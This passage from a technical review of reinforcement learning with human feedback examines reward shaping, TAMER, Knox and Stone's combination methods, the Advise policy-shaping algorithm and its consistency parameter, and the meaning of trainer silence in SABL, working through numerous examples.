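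Protection against bad guidance would be valuable because the model often produces it. Hounwanou and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5 (14 billion parameters) on 20 grid tasks. Its plans covered about 55% of the correct subgoals and included an average of 5.3 subgoals that matched none of the correct ones. The researchers state that wrong scores can slow learning but never change the optimal policy.

Their proof doesn't hold for the formula as written, for much the same reason as the proof for dynamic advice. The formula uses the old subgoal in both terms. When the agent finishes $g$ and moves on to $g'$, one step adds $\gamma\Phi(s',g)$ and the next subtracts $\Phi(s',g')$. These don't cancel, which leaves a bonus for finishing the subgoal. Suppose $c$ is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the agent can either earn a final reward of 1 immediately or first make a one-step detour to complete a subgoal. Without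 shaping, the detour is worth 0.9 and the direct route 1. If the score is 1 for the finished subgoal and 0 otherwise, shaping raises the value of the detour to 1.8 and leaves the direct route at 1. Using the new subgoal in the first term, $\gamma\Phi(s',g') - \Phi(s,g)$, would restore the cancellation.

Hounwanou and colleagues checked their claim on an environment with three states, using potentials up to 20 times as large as the reward, and the optimal policy stayed the same. But that environment has no subgoals that could change. It also shows why the final potential should be zero. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the best value fell from 0.9 to 0.71 (0.9 − 1 + 0.81), where the 0.81 comes from the final state. A potential of −10 in the final state and zero elsewhere would have made it better never to finish. Both problems are easy to fix, and the fixed method would have the guarantee.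 The researchers left it to later experiments to test whether the method speeds up learning.

### A learned model of the trainer

Knox and Stone started from a different view of what a button press means. A trainer who sees a chess program blunder its queen objects immediately, while the reward may not arrive until the program loses the game. The trainer has already thought about the long-term consequences, so the feedback resembles a Q-value more than a reward. Their system TAMER (Teaching Agents Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) treats each press as a label for a recent state and action. From these labels it learns a function Ĥ(s,a) that predicts how the trainer would rate any action, and it takes the action with the highest prediction. The model should weight recent labels more heavily, because trainers seem to change their standards during a session. (A later section covers feedback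 that depends on the learner's current policy.)

TAMER agents learned quickly but often levelled off below the performance that reinforcement learning eventually reached. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) therefore tested eight ways of giving finished models of trainers to a learner that also received the environment's reward. In the table, $B$ is the weight on the trainer's model. The names "reward shaping", "Q augmentation", "action biasing" and "control sharing" come from their later work, and the other names are descriptive.

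| Method | Use of Ĥ | Does the weight decay? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Add $B\hat H(s,a)$ to the reward | Yes |
| Extra feature | Give Ĥ(s,a) to the Q-function as another input | No |
| Initial values | Train Q to imitate a multiple of Ĥ before learning starts | No |
| Q augmentation | Use $Q + B\hat H$ for both choices and updates | No |
| Extra action | Add the action "do what Ĥ prefers" | No |
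| Action biasing | Use $Q + B\hat H$ only for choices | Yes |
| Control sharing | Sometimes let Ĥ choose the action | Yes |
| State potential | Use the highest Ĥ in each state as a potential | No |

Two of these matter most for the rest of the story. In **action biasing**, the learner picks

$$a = \arg\max_a \big[Q(s,a) + B\,\hat H(s,a)\big]$$

and updates Q as if the bonus did not exist. In **control sharing**, the learner follows the trainer's model with a probability set by the current value of $B$, and otherwise chooses in its usual way:

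$$P\big(a = \arg\max_a \hat H(s,a)\big) = \min(B,1)$$

Knox and Stone tested the methods on mountain car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth between two hills to climb one of them and loses a point at each step. The learner used Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that updates towards the value of the action it actually takes next. Knox and Stone used models from two of 19 trainers, one with roughly average results and one with the best. They ran each method at least 30 times, with 500 episodes per run, and multiplied any decaying weight by 0.98 after each episode.

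Action biasing earned the most reward over the whole run with both trainers, followed by control sharing. Only these two methods earned more over the run than the best trainer's model did on its own. The extra feature and the extra action did worst. The state potential had the least effect, although it is the closest of the eight methods to the form that the 1999 theorem covers. Knox and Stone suggest that trainers judge which action is better in a given state and convey little about which states are better, so a potential on states discards most of what they know.

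The starting Q-values made a surprising difference. Ordinary Sarsa did best when they started at 0, which is optimistic in a task where every step earns a reward of −1. But with that start, trying an action can only lower its estimated value. Following the trainer lowered the estimates of the recommended actions, while the actions the trainer disliked stayed at 0 and so looked better. Nearly every combination worked better when the values started at about −120.

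Two years later, Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, retested reward shaping, Q augmentation, action biasing and control sharing, adding a pole-balancing task and a wide range of weights. ("MDP reward" is the environment's reward.) Action biasing and control sharing beat both ordinary Sarsa and the trainer's model alone on both tasks, in total reward and in final performance. On the new task, reward shaping made no significant difference even at its best weight. Methods did better the more directly they influenced the choice of action and the less they interfered with the updates to Q. This is good evidence for not altering the value estimates, though it comes from two small control tasks and, on the new one, from a single model trained by one of the researchers.

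### What sets the strength of the feedback

Under action biasing, a greedy learner follows the trainer whenever the other action's Q-value is higher by less than $B$ times the difference in Ĥ. Suppose Ĥ is 1 for the trainer's preferred action and −1 for the alternative, but the learner has correctly estimated that the alternative is worth 10 points more. If $B$ starts at 10 and shrinks by 2% per episode, the learner overrules the trainer after 35 episodes. If $B$ starts at 100, this takes 149 episodes at the same decay rate, or 29 if $B$ shrinks by 10% per episode. Doubling the feedback value of each button press has the same effect as doubling $B$.

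The same number also has different effects in different methods. A bonus of 1 point on an action choice adds only 1 point, but if the learner can collect it as reward on every step, it adds up to 100 points in the Q-value at a discount factor of 0.99. In control sharing, $B$ is a probability, so it doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, but it also doesn't account for how strongly the learner's own estimates favor a different action. Brys and Taylor call the choice of scale shaping's "hidden tuning problem", because most researchers use many trial runs to set it before the experiment they report. They propose running several differently scaled versions together and combining their decisions.

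Knox and Stone's 2012 work adds one more setting. They wanted trainers to be able to step in during learning, so a single weight that only shrinks would not do. Their solution gives each feature of the state and action a trace between 0 and 1, and calculates the weight afresh at every step:

$$B = c_s\,\frac{e \cdot f}{\|f\|_1}$$

The vector $f$ holds the current features, $e$ holds their traces, and $c_s$ is the maximum weight. Features are scaled between 0 and 1. During training, each trace rises by 0.2 times its feature, and at other times all the traces decay. The trainer therefore has a strong influence in situations like those in recent training and little elsewhere. If a feature is fully active, the weight reaches its maximum after five training steps. For action biasing in mountain car, that maximum was 100. Since Ĥ usually lay between −2 and 2, the bonus could separate two actions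 by up to 400 points, while a good policy loses about 100 points in a whole episode.

Learners with this system did better than ordinary Sarsa in every condition, whether training began at the start or after 20 to 25 episodes. Each condition had only three runs, too few to establish statistical significance, and one of the researchers was the trainer. A careless trainer would have gained influence just as quickly, because the traces measure how recently someone trained the agent, not whether that person was right. Knox and Stone mention an alternative by Sridharan, which raises $B$ when the trainer's model and the learner's Q-values favour the same actions. This method depends on the content of the advice, but agreement is a doubtful measure of reliability early on, when the learner's estimates are poor.

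None of these settings is an estimate of how often the trainer is right, and the trainer's model reflects this only in part. Suppose Ĥ is a plain average of presses worth +1 and −1. An action with a single "right", perhaps an accident, has an average of 1, while an action with 95 "right" and 5 "wrong" has an average of 0.9. The action with almost no evidence therefore gets the larger bonus. No choice of weight or decay rate can correct this, because both apply to the average, which doesn't include the number of labels. Griffith and colleagues' algorithm Advise, which they compared with these methods in 2013, uses the counts instead.

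## Policy shaping: feedback as evidence about the best action

When a trainer presses "wrong", the methods in the previous section all add a number whose size the designer has to choose. Griffith and colleagues avoид this choice with an algorithm called Advise, which treats the label as evidence about whether the action was the best one available. Advise considers how likely the trainer would be to press "wrong" if the action were the best, and how likely if it were not. It then uses Bayes' theorem to turn a collection of labels into the probability that the action is best. The only number it needs for this is the *consistency* C, the probability that a label agrees with the optimal policy.

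C describes the labels, not how confident the trainer feels. Griffith and colleagues assume that the trainer knows the right answer and that errors occur in communicating it to the learner, as when a finger slips. Each label then has the same independent chance of being wrong, regardless of the state or which button the trainer pressed. Zhang and colleagues note that this accounts for human error only coarsely.

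### From labels to a policy

Take one action in one state, with $u$ "right" labels and $v$ "wrong" ones. If the action is optimal, each "right" has probability C and each "wrong" has probability 1 − C, so the labels have probability $C^u(1-C)^v$. If it isn't optimal, the two probabilities swap and the labels have probability $C^v(1-C)^u$. Suppose that the action was as likely to be optimal as not before any labels arrived. Then Bayes' theorem gives

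$$P(a \text{ is optimal}) = \frac{C^u(1-C)^v}{C^u(1-C)^v + C^v(1-C)^u} = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

where Δ = u − v is the net label count. At a consistency of 0.8, one net "right" gives a probability of 0.8, two give 0.94, and one net "wrong" gives 0.2. This is the *per-action form*. It uses only the labels on the action itself, so any number of actions in a state can be optimal.

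Griffith and colleagues used a different formula in their experiments, because they assumed that the trainer has exactly one optimal action in mind. If action $a$ is the optimal one, its own labels should be mostly "right" and the labels on every other action mostly "wrong". Multiplying the likelihoods for all the actions, and dropping factors that are the same for every hypothesis, gives the *single-best form*:

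$$\pi_F(a) \propto C^{\Delta_a}(1-C)^{\sum_{j\neq a}\Delta_j}$$

This looks more complicated than it is. The exponent of 1 − C covers every action except $a$. Dividing by $(1-C)$ raised to the sum over all the actions, which is the same number whichever $a$ we consider, leaves

$$\pi_F(a) \propto \left(\frac{C}{1-C}\right)^{\Delta_a} = \exp\!\left(\Delta_a \ln\frac{C}{1-C}\right)$$

So each net label adds a fixed amount, ln(C/(1 − C)), to the log-odds of that action against any other. The table lists this amount for several values of C, along with the number of net labels needed to move an action from even odds to at least 99 to 1.

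| Consistency C | Odds multiplied by | Log-odds per net label | Net labels for 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | never |
| 0.55 | 1.22 | 0.20 | 23 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.39 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 2.94 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 | 1 |

When the probability that the trainer's feedback is correct falls below 0.5, the log-odds are negative, so a "right" counts against the action. A learner that knows which kind of trainer it has can therefore learn as much from one who is reliably wrong as from one who is reliably right.

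The formula repairs the fault that ended the previous section, because at any consistency above 0.5 a single accidental "right" now counts for much less than a long record of mostly "right" labels. But it keeps only the difference between the numbers of "right" and "wrong" labels. An action with 10 "right" labels and no "wrong" ones gets the same weight as an action with 50 and 40, although a trainer who contradicts himself that often probably doesn't have a consistency of 0.8. A learner with a fixed C has no way to use that clue. (The next section describes how a learner can estimate C.)

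### How sure the learner is about its own Q-values

Advise also needs the probability that each action is the best one given the rewards, which ordinary Q-values don't provide. An agent could have estimated Q-values of 10 for left and 8 for right from a thousand trips or from two.

*Bayesian Q-learning*, by Dearden, Friedman and Russell, replaces each estimate with a probability distribution. It assumes that the total discounted reward after taking an action, and acting optimally from then on, follows a normal distribution. The mean of that distribution is the Q-value, and its precision is one divided by its variance. Both are unknown, so the learner maintains a *normal-gamma* distribution over them, which needs four numbers for each state and action. One is the current best guess at the Q-value, and another acts as a count of the observations behind it, so the normal-gamma distribution narrows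 as experience accumulates.

The probability that action $a$ is the best then follows from asking, for every possible value $q$, how likely it is that $a$ is worth $q$ and every other action is worth less:

$$\pi_R(a) = \int p_a(q) \prod_{b \neq a} P(Q_b < q)\, dq$$

Suppose, for simplicity, that the learner's beliefs about the values of left and right are normally distributed, with means of 10 and 8 and standard deviations of 3 and 4. Left is then the better action with probability 0.66. If the means stayed the same but both standard deviations were ten times smaller, the probability would be above 0.9999.

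The learner can estimate each action's probability of being best by sampling instead of computing the integral. In each round, it draws a random value from every action's distribution and records which action has the highest. The fraction of rounds in which an action has the highest value approximates its probability of being best. With too few rounds, an action with a small chance of being best may never have the highest value. If that happens over 1,000 rounds, its estimated probability is zero, and multiplying by the feedback policy leaves it at zero however many "right" labels it has.

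These probabilities are approximate. Dearden and colleagues treat the beliefs about different states and actions as independent, though they acknowledge this is likely false, because the value of each state depends on the values of the states that follow it. The method also tends to explore too little. Griffith and colleagues corrected this with an extra exploration parameter, which they tuned by hand to 0.5 for one of their games and 0.0001 for the other.

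Both sides of the combination leave out how much actions differ in value. Dearden and colleagues point out that the probability that an action is best ignores how much better it might be, and when labeling actions, a trainer presses the same "wrong" button for a wasted step as for a fatal one.

### Multiplying the two policies

Advise treats the labels and the rewards as conditionally independent sources of evidence and multiplies them, as in the rule from the background section:

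$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_R(a) \times \pi_F(a)$$

Suppose a state has three actions, and the policy learned from reward gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The trainer has labelled action 1 "right" twice and action 3 "wrong" once, for net counts of 2, 0 and −1. At a consistency of 0.8, the single-best form gives the actions weights of 4² = 16, 4⁰ = 1 and 4⁻¹ = 0.25. Multiplying these by the reward policy's probabilities gives 3.2, 0.7 and 0.025, and dividing by their sum gives about 0.82, 0.18 and 0.01. A later section derives a policy of the same multiplied form from a KL penalty.

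| Feedback policy | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Single-best, C = 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| Single-best, C = 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Single-best, C = 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Per-action, C = 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.04 |

With the same labels and experience, the probability of action 1 ranges from 0.28 to 0.99 depending on C. Experience favours action 2 by a log-odds of 1.25. If the trainer labelled nothing else, action 1 would need one net label to overtake action 2 at a consistency of 0.8, and seven at 0.55.

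The last row shows that the choice of formula matters as much as C. At the same consistency of 0.8, the per-action form still ranks action 2 first. It gives the three actions probabilities of 0.94, 0.5 and 0.2, with the 0.5 going to action 2 because it has no labels. A probability can't exceed 1, so "right" labels can at most double an action's weight relative to an unlabelled action. The reward policy favours action 2 over action 1 by 3.5 to 1, so no number of "right" labels on action 1 could put it ahead. "Wrong" labels have no such limit, since they can push a probability arbitrarily close to zero.

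This weakness comes from multiplying probabilities, not from assuming that several actions may be optimal. When each action can be optimal or not independently of the others, Bayes' theorem multiplies odds instead. If 0.2 is the probability that action 1 is optimal, its odds are 0.25. Two labels multiply those odds by 16, which gives a probability of 0.8, while action 2 stays at 0.7. Anyone who uses the per-action form should therefore check how the rest of the system combines the resulting probabilities.

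### Tests with a simulated trainer

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two arcade games. In Pac-Man, on a 5 × 5 grid, the player earned 10 points for each of two food pellets and 500 for eating both, and lost 500 if the single ghost caught it. In Frogger, on a 4 × 4 grid, the player earned 500 for crossing a road and lost 500 if it hit one of two cars or one of two water hazards. In both games, the player lost a point at each time step.

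A program simulated the trainer so that the researchers could control the quality of the feedback. A person first marked the optimal action in every state. After each move, the program gave a label with probability L, the *feedback likelihood*, and the label was correct with probability C. Where a state had several optimal actions, the researchers subtracted 10 points from the reward of all but one of them, so that the assumption of a single best action was true.

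The researchers compared Advise with reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing, each on top of Bayesian Q-learning. For these three, a label was worth plus or minus a fixed reward, and the weight on the feedback for an action rose by 1 with each label and fell by 0.001 at all other time steps. The researchers chose whichever reward of 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 worked best with perfect feedback, and kept it for the other settings. In Frogger, reward shaping had to use a reward of 1, because larger rewards could send the learner into endless loops.

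The scores below are averages and standard deviations of the total reward over 300 episodes. A score of 0 matches Bayesian Q-learning without feedback, and 1 is the maximum possible. The accompanying learning curves are averages over 500 runs.

| Feedback | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1, C = 1 | Pac-Man | 0.77 ± 0.02 | 0.58 ± 0.02 | 0.34 ± 0.03 | 0.54 ± 0.02 |
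| L = 1, C = 1 | Frogger | 0.45 ± 0.04 | 0.16 ± 0.05 | 0.07 ± 0.06 | 0.11 ± 0.07 |
| L = 1, C = 0.55 | Pac-Man | −0.01 ± 0.11 | −0.33 ± 0.17 | −2.87 ± 0.12 | −0.47 ± 0.30 |
| L = 1, C = 0.55 | Frogger | 0.02 ± 0.07 | 0.05 ± 0.06 | −0.32 ± 0.13 | 0 ± 0.08 |
| L = 0.1, C = 1 | Pac-Man | 0.21 ± 0.05 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.01 ± 0.12 | 0.14 ± 0.04 |
| L = 0.1, C = 1 | Frogger | 0.16 ± 0.06 | 0.04 ± 0.06 | 0.02 ± 0.07 | 0.03 ± 0.07 |
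| L = 0.5, C = 0.8 | Pac-Man | 0.13 ± 0.08 | 0.25 ± 0.04 | −0.18 ± 0.19 | 0.17 ± 0.12 |
| L = 0.5, C = 0.8 | Frogger | 0.22 ± 0.06 | 0.09 ± 0.06 | 0.01 ± 0.07 | 0.05 ± 0.07 |

The published table lists L = 0.1 and C = 1.0 under "Reduced Consistency", and L = 1.0 and C = 0.55 under "Reduced Frequency", but the paper's text defines the two conditions the other way round. The table above follows the text, which also gives the −2.87 as an example of reduced consistency. In a separate test at C = 0.55, action biasing in Pac-Man did worse than no feedback, which fits a score of −0.33 but not 0.16. The slip may date from a revision, since a reviewer had complained that the table and the figures listed the conditions in different orders. A co-author's dissertation, *Policy-Based Exploration for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, 2020), reprints the published table with the same labels.

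Advise had the best score in six of the eight cases, by a wide margin when the feedback was perfect. With nearly random labels, it did about as well as a learner without feedback, since one net label at C = 0.55 hardly changes the odds. Control sharing did terribly with these labels because a single label raises its weight to 1, which makes the learner do whatever the feedback favours. The weight then takes 1,000 steps to fade.

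Advise lost to action biasing twice. In Frogger at C = 0.55 the gap was small, 0.02 against 0.05, and no method gained much from the labels. In Pac-Man with L = 0.5 and C = 0.8, reward shaping beat Advise as well. Griffith and colleagues suggest that action biasing gave the feedback too much influence there, but that labels were frequent enough for this to push the learner towards the goal without doing harm. If so, Advise gave the feedback less weight than would have been useful, even with the correct consistency value.

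The comparison at C = 0.55 is somewhat unfair to the other methods, because Advise had the true consistency while they had settings chosen for perfect feedback. Griffith and colleagues argue that no one could have derived the other methods' parameters from C. That is mostly right, but someone who knew the labels were close to random could have set the reward for a label to zero. Action biasing would then have scored 0 in Pac-Man by definition, level with Advise.

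Their next test supports this. They tried rewards of 0, 500 and 1,000 for action biasing. In Pac-Man, a reward of 1,000 did better than learning without feedback at C = 0.8 but far worse at C = 0.55, where 0 was best. So action biasing also requires information about how reliable the trainer is, but in a less convenient form, because the reward size combines that information with the scale of the game's rewards.

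The case for Advise is clearest in a larger game. The researchers extended Frogger to a 6 × 6 grid with four cars and 33,360 states, and ran 50,000 episodes with L = 0.5 and C = 0.8, averaging 160 runs. This time a program marked the best actions, using the results of 500 long training runs. With all settings unchanged, Advise still learned faster than the learner without feedback, but the other three methods did no better than that learner. The decay rate probably explains much of this. A weight that disappears 1,000 steps after a label helps little if the learner takes longer than that to return to the same state. The designer could slow the decay, but would have to find the right rate again for each new game. In Advise, the net label count doesn't decay and C doesn't depend on the size of the grid.

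### Guessing the consistency wrong

Nobody knows a real trainer's exact C, so the learner has to use an estimate, Ĉ. Griffith and colleagues generated labels with L = 0.5 and a true consistency of 0.8, and tested Advise with estimates of 0.55, 0.8 and 1.0. At 0.55, the learning curves were close to those without feedback. In both games, the correct estimate of 0.8 did better and 1.0 did best.

An overestimate of Ĉ can beat the correct value because Bayes' theorem gives the probability that each action is the best, but doesn't determine how the learner should choose among them. Here the learner chooses each action with that probability, so if it is 82% sure of one action, it chooses others 18% of the time. Raising Ĉ reduces this exploration, which helps when the feedback is good enough to do without it. The reward policy may also be overconfident, because Bayesian Q-learning tends to settle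 too early. If so, giving the labels extra weight would partly compensate.

As Ĉ approaches 1, the feedback policy puts all its probability on the action with the highest net count, and the learner uses its experience of reward only to break ties. This is tolerable if labels are plentiful. At a true consistency of 0.8, an optimal action has more "right" than "wrong" labels 97% of the time after ten labels, but only 80% of the time after one.

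The paper recommends setting Ĉ to "the closest overestimate" of the true value, but warns that overestimating can lead to a suboptimal policy, especially when feedback is very infrequent. Suppose a bad action is accidentally labeled "right" and the other actions in that state have no labels. With Ĉ close to 1, the learner repeats the bad action until "wrong" labels cancel the mistake, which takes 1.7 labels on average if the true consistency is 0.8. Getting those labels takes about three visits to the state if half of all moves are labeled, but about 167 if 1% are. At Ĉ = 0.8, the accidental label only multiplies the odds by 4, which a modest amount of reward evidence can reverse.

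The experiment did not test that danger. It used a single feedback likelihood, 0.5, and no experiment in the paper went below 0.1, although one reviewer had asked for likelihoods under 1%. The same reviewer proposed the advice to err upwards, which the researchers adopted. In a shorter version of the paper, Griffith and colleagues said that overestimating boosted learning only "slightly", and recommended an estimate as close as possible to the true value. The shorter version's advice is safer. Three values of Ĉ at one setting are weak support for a general rule to err upwards, and the rule is hard to follow because a person who could identify the closest overestimate would already know C.

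In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021) later returned to the 5 × 5 Pac-Man game with simulated trainers who labelled 20% of moves. They fixed Ĉ at 0.8 while varying the trainers' true consistency, and found a "severe impact" on performance when the estimate was wrong. For a trainer whose true consistency is 0.2, an estimate of 0.8 makes the learner shift an action's log-odds by 1.39 in the wrong direction with each label.

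The same error in Ĉ also changes a label's weight more when the trainer seems nearly perfect, so the estimate needs the most care there. Estimating 0.59 when the true value is 0.55 raises the weight from 0.20 to 0.36. Estimating 0.99 when the true value is 0.95 raises it from 2.94 to 4.60, a change ten times as large.

### What the reviewers doubted

In the reviews published by the conference, one of the paper's three reviewers objected that multiplying two policies gives them equal weight, even if one is much less reliable. Griffith and colleagues replied, in a response published with the reviews, that the probabilities already account for reliability. If C is near 0.5, the feedback policy is almost flat and the product is almost the same as the reward policy. The reply is right, as the row for C = 0.55 in the worked example illustrates.

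Their answer is weaker for the other half of the product. It depends on the reward policy being as sure of itself as the evidence warrants, and the researchers had to tune a parameter by hand in each game to get near that. Later users often gave up the uncertainty estimates altogether and used ordinary Q-learning. With a softmax policy at temperature τ, the product becomes

$$\pi(a) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\tau} + \Delta_a \ln\frac{C}{1-C}\right)$$

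This is the same as adding a bonus of τ ln(C/(1 − C)) to the Q-value for each net label. At C = 0.8, the bonus is 1.39 points at a temperature of 1 and 0.14 points at a temperature of 0.1. Lowering the temperature during training therefore weakens the advice, even if C stays the same.

The formula also bears on the same reviewer's complaint that counting labels turns them into values after all. Griffith and colleagues replied that the count never enters the learner's estimates of long-term reward, and elsewhere in the reply they called action biasing the method most similar to theirs. With a softmax learner, the two methods are nearly the same. Advise adds a reason for the size of the bonus, and its bonus grows with the number of labels and never fades.

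Another reviewer objected that assuming people know only one optimal action is too strong. The reply was that Advise can use either formula, and that assuming a single best action gets more information from each label, because approving one action also counts against the others. If a trainer approves of two actions, both still become more probable than the rest, only more slowly. For example, with net counts of 3, 3 and 0 at C = 0.8, the formula gives the first two actions just under half the probability each. A trainer who marks a good alternative "wrong" is a harder case, which the experiments avoided by changing the rewards.

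Sahni, Harrison and colleagues (2016) studied that case in *Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, using grids with several equally good routes to a goal. They gave a softmax Q-learner labels on 30% of its moves. Some simulated trainers approved of every optimal action, while others approved of only one route and marked the alternatives "wrong". They had the learner use different reliabilities for labels on optimal and non-optimal actions. With their values, a "right" multiplied the odds that an action was optimal by 3.5 and a "wrong" halved them, a difference that a single C can't represent.

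Trainers who approved of only some of the optimal actions often did better. One grid had two optimal routes, one of which ran beside pits that subtracted 10 points and ended the episode. A trainer who insisted on the safe route taught the learner fastest. Even a trainer who insisted on the route beside the pits did better than one who approved of both routes. Average reward stopped being significantly below the optimum after 109 episodes with the trainer who insisted on the pit route, and after 177 with the one who approved of both. Restricting exploration helped more than accurate labels did. But when the learner started each episode at a random position in a larger grid with pits, the trainers who approved of every optimal action did best, because the learner had to know what to do everywhere.

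So the assumption does less damage than the reviewer feared when the task always starts in the same place, and more when the starting place varies. It may also matter when people give the feedback. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) suggests that its 26 participants did better than a simulated trainer with one fixed policy because the participants did not discourage other ways of winning.

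Two of the three reviewers found the evidence thin. One thought the two games too easy, and the other doubted that the gains justified so much feedback. The second reviewer added that the simulated trainer's knowledge would be more useful as demonstrations, which could give the learner a good policy from the start. Griffith and colleagues replied that criticising a move is sometimes easier than performing the whole task well, and that simple games let them vary the feedback systematically. Both points are fair, but they don't show that the method works on larger problems. Even in the 6 × 6 Frogger game, the method stores a separate count for each action in each state. In a task with continuous states, the learner will almost never receive two labels in exactly the same state, so the counts won't build up.

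In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replaced the counts with a neural network trained on the labels to predict whether an action is optimal, which lets the network apply a label to similar states. The training objective includes C, which they set to the true share of correct labels. They tested the method on a simulated two-joint robot arm that had to reach a target. Averaged over 100 random choices of the other settings, total reward was 16% higher than without feedback when every label was correct, 4% higher when 75% were, and 2% lower when 60% were. Only the first difference was statistically significant. With the best settings they found, the gains were 35%, 15% and 6%, and the first two were significant.

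Those results extend policy shaping well beyond small grids, though the method becomes less simple. Wei and colleagues multiplied the learner's policy by the per-action form, so a "right" could at most double an action's probability relative to that of an action the network was unsure about. Because the network might fit the errors in the labels, they also gradually forced its outputs back towards 0.5, halving the permitted range every 23,000 to 230,000 steps, depending on the setting. Advise had made this kind of schedule for fading out the feedback unnecessary.

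Griffith and colleagues gave their weakest answer to the objection that trainers can be systematically wrong. A reviewer gave the example of teaching a rat to pull a chain. The trainer first rewards the rat for going near the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Griffith and colleagues replied that such feedback would guide exploration, and that the policy learned from reward would take over once the feedback subsided.

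That works if the early labels apply to states the learner only passes through on its way to the chain, but it doesn't work well if the trainer's standard changes within a single state. Suppose the trainer has labelled "stay near the chain" as "right" ten times and now wants the learner to touch it. The ten labels keep their full weight after the trainer stops giving them. At C = 0.8 they favour staying by about a million to one, so the learner will hardly ever touch the chain and earn a "right" for it. The trainer would have to press "wrong" about ten times to undo them, or the learner would need an enormous amount of evidence from reward.

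Advise applies the same arithmetic to honest mistakes. C measures how often labels are wrong, assuming that errors are independent. But a trainer who misunderstands a situation will give the same wrong label every time it comes up. Ten such labels contain no more information than one, so together they should multiply the odds by at most 4. Advise instead multiplies the odds by 4 for each label.

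## Real teachers: silence, several trainers and unknown consistency

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise only with simulated trainers. Two years later, Cederborg and colleagues tested it on labels from 26 volunteers. Each volunteer watched videos of Pac-Man games that the experimenters had played, and pressed one button for "correct action" and another for "bad action". Everyone judged the same moves, so differences between the resulting learners had to come from the labels.

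A softmax Q-learner received one person's labels before its first game. The researchers fixed C at an assumed 0.7 rather than measuring it. They used the per-action form, so a single "right" raised an action's weight 40% above that of an unlabelled action, and a single "wrong" lowered it 40% below. The score was the expected reward of the learner's best current policy, averaged over 1,000 games of training. Learners always found an optimal policy eventually, so a higher average meant faster learning.

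| Source of the labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, open instructions | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence counts as "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence counts as "could be better" | 459 | 410 |

With open instructions, people's labels produced twice the simulated teacher's gain on the first board and about three times its gain on the second. The published margins of error are only 1 and 4 points, but they were calculated as if all 780 training runs were independent, when each person's labels were used in 30 of them. Treating each of the 26 people as one independent sample widens the margins to at most about 6 and 22 points, and the gain from people's labels is still larger.

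The simulated teacher did worse because it accepted only one way to win and marked other winning moves "wrong", while people could approve of several strategies. Trainers with a single strategy often had an advantage in Sahni and colleagues' grids when the starting place was fixed. But in Pac-Man the ghost turns at random, so games soon diverge and the learner faces many situations. The result shows that people can beat a teacher with one fixed plan. A simulated teacher that recognised every good move might have done better than either.

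### What silence means

The volunteers pressed neither button for about 30% of the moves. To see whether instructions could change what this silence meant, Cederborg and colleagues had everyone judge the same videos again, in mirror image. They told half the group that Pac-Man would take silence as approval, and asked them to press "bad" whenever Pac-Man could have done better and "correct" only when they were sure the move was the best. Their scores fell almost exactly to the level of the simulated teacher, probably because the instruction also made them stricter, so that they marked reasonable moves as bad, as the simulated teacher did. The other half were told to approve reasonable moves and reject only serious mistakes, and their scores hardly changed.

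The researchers also varied how the learner interpreted silence. Counting it as "right" worked best, even for people who had been told it would count against Pac-Man. But labelling every move in the videos "right", regardless of feedback, also worked significantly better than labelling every move "wrong". The experimenters played better than chance, so counting silence as approval partly turned their games into demonstrations. If a learner explores at random, most moves that pass without comment will be poor, and the same rule would reinforce them.

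Advise ignores silence, which amounts to assuming that a trainer is equally likely to stay silent after a good move and a bad one. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, dropped that assumption. In their model, the trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. After judging an action correct, the trainer stays silent with probability $\mu^+$ and otherwise presses "right". After judging it incorrect, the trainer stays silent with probability $\mu^-$ and otherwise presses "wrong". Silence then multiplies the odds that the action was correct by

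$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-}{\varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-}$$

A button press multiplies or divides the odds by (1 − ε)/ε, as in Advise with C = 1 − ε. The algorithm, *strategy-aware Bayesian learning* (SABL), is therefore close to Advise with silence as a third kind of label, but it learns only from the trainer, not from environment reward.

If a trainer praises good moves and mostly ignores bad ones, with $\mu^+$ = 0.1, $\mu^-$ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, a "right" multiplies the odds by 19 and silence divides them by about 6. For a trainer who mostly punishes, with the two values of μ swapped, silence multiplies the odds by about 6. If the two values are equal, silence has no effect.

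A second version, I-SABL, infers the values of μ during training. In situations where button presses have already made the correct action clear, it learns whether silence tends to follow correct or incorrect moves, then uses this to interpret silence in situations that are still unclear.

Loftin and colleagues asked people to train an animated dog to run towards rats as they appeared at the edges of a field. In the first study, SABL learned the full task in 53% of sessions, while two algorithms that treated feedback as numerical reward did so in 17% and 19%. In the second study, I-SABL succeeded in 50% of sessions, while a version of SABL that ignored silence succeeded in 23%. Many people in the second study were dog trainers, who tend to give treats and few punishments.

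In tests on a larger task with a simulated trainer who mostly praised, SABL needed 65 steps on average to identify the intended behaviour when given the trainer's strategy, and I-SABL needed 69. SABL needed 153 steps when it ignored silence, and it usually failed to identify the behaviour at all when it treated silence as praise.

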